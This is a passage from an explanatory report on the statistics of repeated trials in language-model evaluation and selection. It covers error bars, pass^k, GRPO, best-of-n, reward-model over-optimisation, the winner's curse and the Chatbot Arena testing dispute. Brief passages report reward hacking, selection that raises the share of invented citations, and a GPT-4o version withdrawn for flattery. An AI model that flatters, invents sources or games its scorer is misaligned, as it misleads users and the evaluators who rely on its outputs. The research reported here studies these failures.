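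Retrying does not help the agent in the first row but helps the one in the second a lot. Most real models fall in between. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is 50% and pass^k is $1/(k+1)$, so pass^8 is 11%. Raising the 50% average to the eighth power would wrongly give 0.4%. The correct procedure is to estimate pass^k for each task and then average the estimates.

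### Why more trials cannot replace more questions

A test score has an error for two reasons. The test contains only some of the questions its authors could have written, and the model might have answered differently on another run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. If each of $N$ questions gets $K$ trials, the variance of the average score is

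$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{between} + \frac{\text{within}}{K}\right),$$

and the standard error is its square root. The "between" term is the variance of the success probabilities across questions, which is large when some questions are easy for the model and others are hard. The "within" term is the average of $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single trial that succeeds with probability $p$.

If 200 questions have success probabilities $p$ that range evenly from 0 to 1, the average of $p$ is 1/2 and the average of $p^2$ is 1/3. The between term is then 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the within term is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

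| Trials per question | Total trials | Standard error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.0 |

Most of the reduction in error comes from the first few repetitions, and further repetitions cannot bring the error below 2.0 points. A developer who used the same 2,000 trials to ask 2,000 different questions would get an error of 1.1 points.

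If a tester runs 200 questions ten times and mistakenly treats the results as 2,000 independent observations, the usual formula also gives an error of 1.1 points, half the true error. Ten answers to one question share that question's difficulty, so they contain much less information than one answer to each of ten questions.

Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy the between term drops out, because the questions are fixed. In the example above, the error is then 2.9 points with one trial and 0.9 with ten, and it approaches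 zero as trials are added. A developer who reruns a fixed set of questions to check for damage after an update can use this smaller error, but one who wants to know how the model will do on users' questions has to use the larger one.

How much repetition helps therefore depends on the size of the within term. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this term for programming. They gave 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a coding practice website, to 16 models, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. LeetCode's judging system decided whether each program passed.

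They calculated a ceiling for each model, the largest factor by which unlimited repetition could reduce the variance:

$$1+\frac{\text{within}}{\text{between}}.$$

In the example with evenly spread probabilities, the ceiling is 3, which would make a confidence interval 42% narrower. The measured ceilings ran from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the highest ceiling. The measured ceilings were this low because, on average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, and repeating such problems adds hardly any information.

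These ceilings would probably be higher in other settings. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 where they could, but say that studies of pass@k more often use 0.6 to 1.0, where results should vary more from run to run. A test with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher ceiling.

They also considered the cost of writing and checking a new problem, which is expensive, against that of running a model once more, which is usually cheap. The best number of repetitions depends on the ratio of the two. With their figures, repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem are ideal when it costs about 88 runs. Two or three runs are worth having in any case, because a single run per question can't show how much of the variation comes from the trials.

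Developers can sometimes remove the trial noise without repeating the test. If a multiple-choice answer is a single token, they can read its probability from the model and use that as the score. This does not work when the model reasons at length before it answers.

Miller advises against removing the noise between trials by setting the temperature to zero. Suppose the 200 questions are true-or-false and the model, at temperature 1, picks the right answer with probabilities that range evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), every probability above one half becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. The noise between trials disappears, but the between term rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error is then 3.5 points, the same as with one trial at temperature 1, and repeating the test can't reduce it. Greedy decoding can also change the score. If the probabilities range evenly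 from 1/3 to 1 instead, the average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero.

### Confidence intervals on small tests

With many questions, a score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The number 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution, which averages of many independent results approximately follow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the approximation is too poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies it.)

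They simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true scores and counted how often the intervals contained the true score. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower for smaller tests. The formula also fails for scores near 0% or 100%. It gives an interval from 85% to 105% for a model that answers 19 of 20 questions correctly, and an interval of zero width for one that answers all 20.

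Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, gives 76% to 99% for 19 successes out of 20. The Bayesian method starts by treating every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the updated distribution for that probability is $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)$, and for 19 out of 20 its middle 95% is also 76% to 99%.

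Grouped questions are a further problem. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without allowing for the grouping. Allowing for it made the standard error about three times as large on DROP and almost twice as large on a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages. Bowyer and colleagues found that even Miller's correction gives confidence intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. They prefer a Bayesian model that gives each group its own difficulty.

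Zhou and colleagues mention more elaborate models of this kind. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) fit layered Bayesian models to test results, and Hariri and colleagues (2025) replace pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success probability. The NIST report uses generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. NIST applied them to results from 22 models on three tests and usually got narrower intervals than with simple averaging. These mixed models require extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

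The mixed models also separate a score's variation between questions from its variation across repeated answers to the same question. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of reasoning problems, one about small tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The language models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their results differed more from one table question to the next. A developer could therefore expect retrying to help more on the logic problems.

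### Comparing two models

Developers usually want to know whether a new model is better than an old one. If both models answered the same questions, developers can use a more sensitive method than comparing total scores. Suppose model A gets 130 of 200 questions right and model B gets 120, a difference of 5 percentage points. Comparing only the totals gives a standard error of 4.8 points for the difference and a 95% interval from about −4 to +14 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

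Now suppose the developer compares the models question by question and finds that they disagreed on only 20. A was right on 15 of these and B on 5. The other 180 give no evidence about which model is better. The standard error of the average difference per question is now 2.2 points, and the interval runs from about +0.7 to +9.3. Miller calls this reduction in error "free" because it needs no new trials. It works whenever the two models tend to get the same questions wrong, as most models do to some extent.

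Developers can use the same formulas to work out in advance how large a test must be. Miller takes two models whose scores range evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and calculates how many questions are needed to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time. He gets 969, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. He seems to have made an error, because he uses a variance of 1/9 for the differences when his assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 730. That figure assumes no noise between trials. With one sampled answer per question, about 3,600 questions are needed.

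Few tests are that large, so small differences between models' scores are often unreliable. Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models by score and compared each with the next one down. Even a paired method could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs at the 95% level, including the top three. A developer who picks the highest-scoring model from such a list is partly selecting for luck.

### Models with equal scores can differ in consistency

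Like the two imaginary agents with the same 70% average, real models can have similar scores but differ in consistency. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times, and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. At temperature 1, two small models scored 46.2% and 46.5% on a general-knowledge test, but the first was consistent on 11% of the questions and the second on 34%.

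A model's overall score can be stable even when its answers to individual questions vary. One small Llama model was consistent on only 11% of questions at temperature 1, yet its score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across the ten repetitions. On a long test, lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out, so the total changes little.

The three medium-sized models in the study, with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters, were consistent on 87% to 99% of questions. But a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the same wrong answer at least nine times in ten on 16% to 18% of the questions, depending on the temperature. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. Three models each answered 993 questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects, five times.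 Scores varied little from run to run, so for tests like these a second run would mostly reproduce the first. The mistakes were systematic, such as missing a restrictive word or preferring common industry practice to the official rules.

Longer and more open tasks can give a very different result. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) ran 41 university-level data science questions 100 times each on GPT-4o at temperature 1. They scored each answer on whether it was complete, was correct and included code that ran. They then measured how much the scores varied between runs, from 0 to 1, where 1 means half the runs succeed fully and half fail completely. Variation was 0 for easy data preparation tasks, 0.66 for medium ones and 0.81 for hard ones. It reached 0.99 for medium charting tasks and 1.00 for hard tasks in supervised learning, which includes regression. Ni and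 colleagues describe a single run on such questions as close to a coin toss.

A hundred runs give a good estimate of the success rate on each question, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, compared with 22 for five runs. The results are much weaker evidence about types of task, because the 41 questions cover nine types and three levels of difficulty, which is fewer than two questions per combination on average. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

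### Are agents becoming more reliable?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this question so far, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested agents based on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. Outcomes varied between attempts even though they set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it.

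For each task with measured success rate $\hat p$, they defined outcome consistency as

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

and averaged this over tasks. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both tests. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

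Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with other measures, such as how well an agent handles reworded instructions and whether its stated confidence matches its results, into an overall reliability score. The score rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The agents may still have become more useful, because the consistency measure deliberately ignores whether an agent succeeds. An agent that fails a task five times out of five scores 1, the same as one that succeeds every time. If an agent improves from solving each task in 10% of trials to 50%, its true consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, even though its pass^3 rises from 0.1% to 12.5%. For a company deciding whether to deploy an agent, pass^k is usually the more relevant figure, and Rabanser and colleagues report a gap between pass@k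 and pass^k.

Five runs is also a small sample for this measure. An agent that succeeds on a task exactly half the time should have a consistency of 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because chance alone often produces four or five matching outcomes. The agents' true consistency was therefore probably somewhat lower than reported. The set of 26 tasks is also well within the size range for which Bowyer and colleagues warn against simple error bars.

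### Do longer tasks make errors less consistent?

An error that appears in every trial needs a different remedy from one that comes and goes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several partners, split models' errors into these two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance has been called error-incoherence.

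Two hypothetical models each write a program that must pass 100 checks. The first fails the same 20 checks every time, and the second fails each check in 20% of runs. Both have an average squared error of 0.2. The first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second model's error consists of 0.04 squared bias and 0.16 variance, so its incoherence is 80%.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family. The tests covered science questions, general knowledge, software repair and questions about safety. When they sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting.

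Harder questions also tend to produce longer reasoning, so the link between length and incoherence could simply reflect difficulty. To check, the researchers split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. On the science questions, the longer half was clearly more incoherent, even though accuracy was almost the same in both halves. Software repair showed the same pattern when samples were split by number of actions. This rules out question difficulty as an explanation, but it doesn't prove that length causes the incoherence. A model that happens to start badly may both reason for longer and reach an unusual answer.

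When the researchers instead told models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for all but Sonnet 4. They suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to notice and correct mistakes. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, up to the 32 they tried, and left the bias unchanged. An agent can't use averaging for actions it can't undo and retry, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

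As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Larger models still made less total error on the hard questions, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support the narrower conclusion that, on tasks with a known correct answer, these models' errors scatter more when the work is longer. The researchers expect bias to dominate where developers have trained a model towards the wrong objective, and they think their tests contained little of that. A model could also pursue one unwanted goal by different means on different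 runs, which might make its outcomes look scattered.

A few trials will usually expose an error that a model makes every time, and more trials of the same question add nothing. Repetition helps testers find errors that a model makes only some of the time. If an error appears in one run out of five, a single trial has an 80% chance of missing it.

### What a published score leaves out

Developers publish test results in the technical reports and system cards that accompany new models. Rabanser and colleagues complain that people who test agents typically report one accuracy figure from a single run. Miller singles out Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models as a notable exception among developers because it gave confidence intervals for many scores, but he found two faults in those intervals. Meta used the formula for right-or-wrong answers even on tests that give partial credit, which tends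 to make the intervals too wide. Its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because Meta ignored the grouping of questions by passage.

If a developer reports 70% on 200 right-or-wrong questions with one trial each, a reader can calculate the 95% interval, which is about ±6.4 points. If the 70% is an average over ten trials per question, the reader can't calculate the interval from the average and the number of trials alone. It could be as narrow as ±2.0 points, if every question has the same success probability, or as wide as ±6.4, if the model always solves the same 140 questions. The average and the number of trials are also not enough to calculate pass^k or to make a paired comparison with another model.

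Zhou and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish both parts of the variance alongside the score. They also released the outcome of every run on every problem, so other researchers can calculate these figures.

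## How do developers select outputs and models by running many trials?

Developers use repeated trials to change the model's probabilities during training, to choose among several answers while a user waits, and to choose which of several finished models to release. They can't approve good answers in advance and store them for users, because users type prompts that nobody has tried and the model writes a new text for each one.

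### Making good answers more probable

Rejection sampling is the simplest of the training methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in stages. The developer first picks a set of prompts and a scorer. The scorer can be a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, or a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then writes several answers to each prompt, the scorer ranks them, and the developer trains the language model further on the best ones.

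Suppose a model solves an equation in 30% of trials. The developer samples ten answers, keeps the three correct ones and discards the rest. Training the model further on these answers raises the probability of their tokens. It also tends to raise the probability of similar answers, including solutions to similar equations, because the same parameters produce them all. Afterwards the model might solve the equation in 45% of trials. Its next answer is still a random draw and will probably not match any of the three word for word.

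Rejection sampling uses many samples. In an experiment in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), a model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, so the researchers generated 65,536 answers to get 2,048 training texts. They then repeated the process with the updated model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used rejection sampling for its Llama 2 chat models. Meta sampled only from the largest version and trained the smaller ones on the answers it selected.

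Rejection sampling learns nothing from the discarded answers. Group-based reinforcement learning uses them too. In its best-known form, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one prompt and the scorer gives each answer a reward $R_i$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. As *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, the algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average $\bar R$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

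$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

(In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative $A_i$ less probable, and the size of $A_i$ sets the strength of the push. With eight answers per group, the values are:

| Correct answers out of 8 | $A$ for each correct answer | $A$ for each wrong answer |
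|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success among failures, and discourages a lone failure among successes just as strongly. If all eight answers get the same reward, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens in 0.8% of groups when the model solves a problem half the time, but in 92% when it solves the problem 99% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 prompts and found that the share of such groups rose towards 100% as training went on. A variant of the algorithm that replaces these groups with new samples learned fastest, but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

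*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared rejection sampling with GRPO on counting problems whose answer is a single whole number, using a small open model from the Qwen3 family. At temperature 1, rejection sampling raised the model's accuracy from 42.5% to 51–54%, depending on the training prompts, and GRPO raised it to 70–77%. Some of these gains may come from formatting, because a control run that rewarded the model for stating any final answer, right or wrong, reached 60%. With greedy decoding, however, the control scored slightly below the original model's 67%, while rejection sampling scored 66–70% and GRPO scored 74–79%.

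One likely reason for the gap is that most training texts from rejection sampling come from problems that are already easy for the model. In a set where 34 of 100 prompts were hard, only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers came from hard prompts. Sampling in three rounds, using the updated model each time, closed about 30% of the gap on a smaller set of prompts.

GRPO did not increase the number of problems the model could solve with many tries. The original model solved 98% of 100 test problems at least once in 64 tries, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) had found a similar pattern on several mathematics tests, where the trained models did better with a few tries but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds.

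*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for a right answer even when the reasoning is wrong. When its researchers required both the answer and the reasoning to be correct, they found that training helped at every value of k. The objection is somewhat persuasive for problems with short numerical answers, including Chaudhry's, because a model given 64 tries may guess the answer by luck. The dispute matters less to a user who gets one answer, because both sides agree that training makes a single try more likely to succeed.

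The size of the group also affects how varied the model's answers remain after training. In *F-GRPO* (2026), a model trained with groups of 2 averaged 36.2% on mathematics tests with one try and 75.0% with 256 tries. Groups of 8 gave 37.3% and 64.1%, and groups of 32 gave 39.2% and 70.1%. A developer who plans to generate many answers and pick the best might therefore train a model differently from one who plans to show users the first answer.

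### Choosing among answers as the model writes them

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ answers to a user's prompt, a scorer rates them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change. If 30% of its answers are good and the scorer never makes a mistake, best-of-8 fails only when all eight answers are bad, so it succeeds with probability

$$1-0.7^8 \approx 94\%.$$

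This is the model's pass@8, and it is an upper limit on the success rate with any real scorer. Suppose a scorer approves 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and the software picks at random among the approved answers. If 30 of 100 answers are good, the scorer approves 27 good ones and 14 bad ones, so about 66% of approved answers are good. Best-of-8 then succeeds about 65% of the time, and generating a thousand answers instead of eight would add only one percentage point.

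Majority voting needs no scorer, because the software samples several answers and returns the most common final result. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right in 60% of trials, a vote among 5 trials is right 68% of the time and a vote among 25 is right 85% of the time. If the model is right in only 40% of trials, a vote among 25 is right 15% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. A model that is right in 30% of trials will usually win a large vote if its mistakes are spread over many different answers, but will usually lose if 40% of its trials give the same wrong answer. Like the averaging that Hägele and colleagues tested, voting therefore removes scatter but leaves consistent errors in place. It also requires results that a program can match, such as numbers, so it doesn't work directly on essays.

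Output filters are a third method. A filter checks each answer before the user sees it, and if it detects a problem, it blocks the answer or has the model generate another. Suppose a service produces 100 million outputs a day and one in 10,000 contains a certain serious failure. A filter that catches 95% of these 10,000 daily failures stops 9,500, and the other 500 still reach users.

Adding a second filter that also catches 95% of failures would leave 25 a day if the two filters' mistakes were unrelated. If both miss the same failures, all 500 remain. Filters also block acceptable outputs, and a false alarm rate of only 0.1% would block about 100,000 of them a day, more than ten for every failure caught.

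### Why harder selection can make answers worse

Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one (best-of-n) can make the result worse, because a high score may come from a scoring error. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the top score, perhaps because it is long and confidently worded. Best-of-8 will select such an answer in only 0.8% of cases, but best-of-1,000 will select one in 63% of cases and best-of-5,000 in 99%. When n is that large, the procedure mainly selects answers that were scored wrongly.

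Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality of the answers. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons between pairs of answers, then used the smaller models to select answers. As selection became stricter, true quality at first rose and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

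They measured how hard they were selecting by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much the distribution of selected answers differs from the model's original one. For best-of-n it is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d$ as the square root of this quantity, the gain in true quality followed

$$R = d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. The gain is greatest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the formula gives:

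| Answers generated | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Here the first eight answers bring more than two thirds of the possible gain, and the gain declines slowly after its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then checked it with up to 60,000 answers per prompt. Larger scorers and more training data gave better results, though scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning also led to over-optimisation, which followed a slightly different formula.

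Ordinary random error in the scores does not explain the decline. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then on average 1 point better, and an answer that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better. The scores exaggerate the gain, but harder selection always helps a little. Gao and colleagues conclude that the scorers must make some other kind of error. Errors concentrated among the highest scores, as in the one-in-1,000 example, would cause a decline.

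Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how far a developer can safely push selection with a given amount of training data for the scorer. They trained small scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people, and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

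$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, harder selection brings no further benefit and risks a decline. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40%. The formula fitted their results very well, but so did one with $\log M$ in place of its square root, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

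*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality can follow four patterns: rising then falling, rising throughout, falling from the start, or falling then recovering. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports the rise and fall with best-of-n, and proposes a "pessimistic" selection rule, which marks down uncertain scores. With this rule, results kept improving as $n$ grew. A developer who doesn't want to rely on a formula can have people rate the selected answers at several values of $n$ and choose the value with the highest ratings.

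### Why the winning model's score is too high

Late in development, a company usually has several candidate models that differ in the details of their training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes such candidates as tending to perform similarly overall, though each does better on some tasks and worse on others. The company has to compromise when choosing between them, and a clear lead on one prominent test can determine which model it picks.

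Choosing the highest score creates a bias even if every test is fair. Suppose 27 candidates are equally good, each with a true score of 70%, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 2 points. Some candidates will be lucky and others unlucky, and the company will pick the luckiest. For normally distributed errors, the expected excess of the best score is:

| Equally good candidates | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
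|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The highest of the 27 scores will therefore be about 74% on average, although the candidate that earned it is no better than the others. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The excess is smaller when all candidates answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises all their scores together. If the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess for 27 candidates falls from 2.0 to about 1.4 standard errors.

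Real candidates also differ in quality, so selecting the top scorer tends to find a better model as well as overstate its score. Suppose the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, equal to the standard error of the test. The best of 27 will score about 5.7 points above the average candidate. Half of that gap, about 2.8 points, reflects higher quality, and the rest is luck that inflates the score the company reports.

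Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the excess for the leaders of 14 public rankings in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly drew random subsets of each test's questions, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the whole test. Scaled to the full number of questions, the excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks and 173 ranked models, they lowered the joint leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. This correction is only about half a standard error, probably because all the models did the same tasks and most were clearly worse than the leaders. But it is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

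The bias can grow quickly in automated development. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied models that rewrite their own instructions and keep each new version that scores better on a small test. The final score was higher than accuracy on questions not used for selection, by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Developers can remove the bias by choosing the winner on one set of questions and measuring it on another. Hu and Tang did this with 64 fresh questions, comparing the first and last versions of the instructions. The estimated gain was right on average, though individual estimates were off by about 6 points. If a company retests its candidates on the fresh questions and switches to the best one, it has made a new selection and needs another fresh set to measure it.

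### The dispute over private testing

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores corresponds to the odds that one will beat the other. Singh and colleagues found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there without having to publish all the results. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one provider tested 27 variants before publicly releasing a model that ranked second.

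To show that chance alone can help a company, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. In a second test, two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues recommended that the operator publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, and they disclose this in the paper.

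Arena, the operator, replied that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. Arena made a stronger point about the size of the benefit, which it estimated in its own analysis at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each.

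A rough calculation supports that figure. On a scale where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 13. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objects in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping companies find their best variant is part of a ranking's purpose.

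Arena seems to be right that luck alone adds far less than 50 or 100 points. The complaint about unequal access is separate, because a company that tests 27 variants also collects more user data and can find a better model. Arena says any company may test as many variants as its capacity allows. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic laboratories, and suspect that only some providers knew about the option.

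Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test multiple private variants. Arena marks a score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. The new votes are free of the selection bias, but the score keeps some of it if Arena also counts the old ones. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, an excess of 11 points would shrink to about 7. The policy also requires companies that list a model before its public release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release.

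### Which properties selection controls

Whether developers select training texts, answers or whole models, they directly control only what the scorer measures. The effect on any other behaviour $B$ depends on how often the scorer accepts outputs that show it:

$$P(B \mid \text{selected}) = P(B)\,\frac{P(\text{selected}\mid B)}{P(\text{selected})}.$$

Suppose 5% of a model's answers cite an invented source. If the scorer accepts 30% of answers with or without an invented source, the share among selected answers stays at 5%. But if a citation makes an answer look more convincing, and the scorer accepts 60% of the answers with an invented source and 30% of the rest, the share rises to 9.5%. The developer didn't ask for invented sources and may not notice the increase, since the average score improves. Selecting for user approval can increase flattery in the same way, as OpenAI found with a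 version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025.

A scorer that only checks whether an answer is correct also does not control how the model reaches it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* points out that GRPO reinforces all correct answers in a group equally. A model can therefore earn the same reward whether it settles on one solution or produces many.

Control is also weaker on prompts unlike those in the tests. In Chaudhry's experiment, answers that reached the length limit counted as wrong, so training discouraged overlong answers. On test problems similar to the training problems, the share of answers that reached the limit fell from 4% to 3% after GRPO training on easy prompts, but rose to 8% or 9% after training on the two sets that included harder prompts. On longer and harder problems, the share rose from 13% to between 26% and 48%.

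Rare failures are the hardest to remove by selection because they seldom appear among the samples. A failure that occurs in one answer in 10,000 appears in only about one in 1,250 groups of eight answers. The other groups contain no example of the failure for training to make less likely.

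## How many trials does it take to rule out a rare failure?

A failure that is too rare for training to remove may also be too rare to appear in a test. A test in which the failure doesn't appear puts an upper limit on how often it happens, but no number of trials can prove that it never happens.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that $n$ trials in a row contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

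$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A model that fails more often than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

| Trials, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
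| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch et al. (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who claimed complication rates of zero. Engineers use the same reasoning to decide how many test runs a machine must complete without failure, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes.

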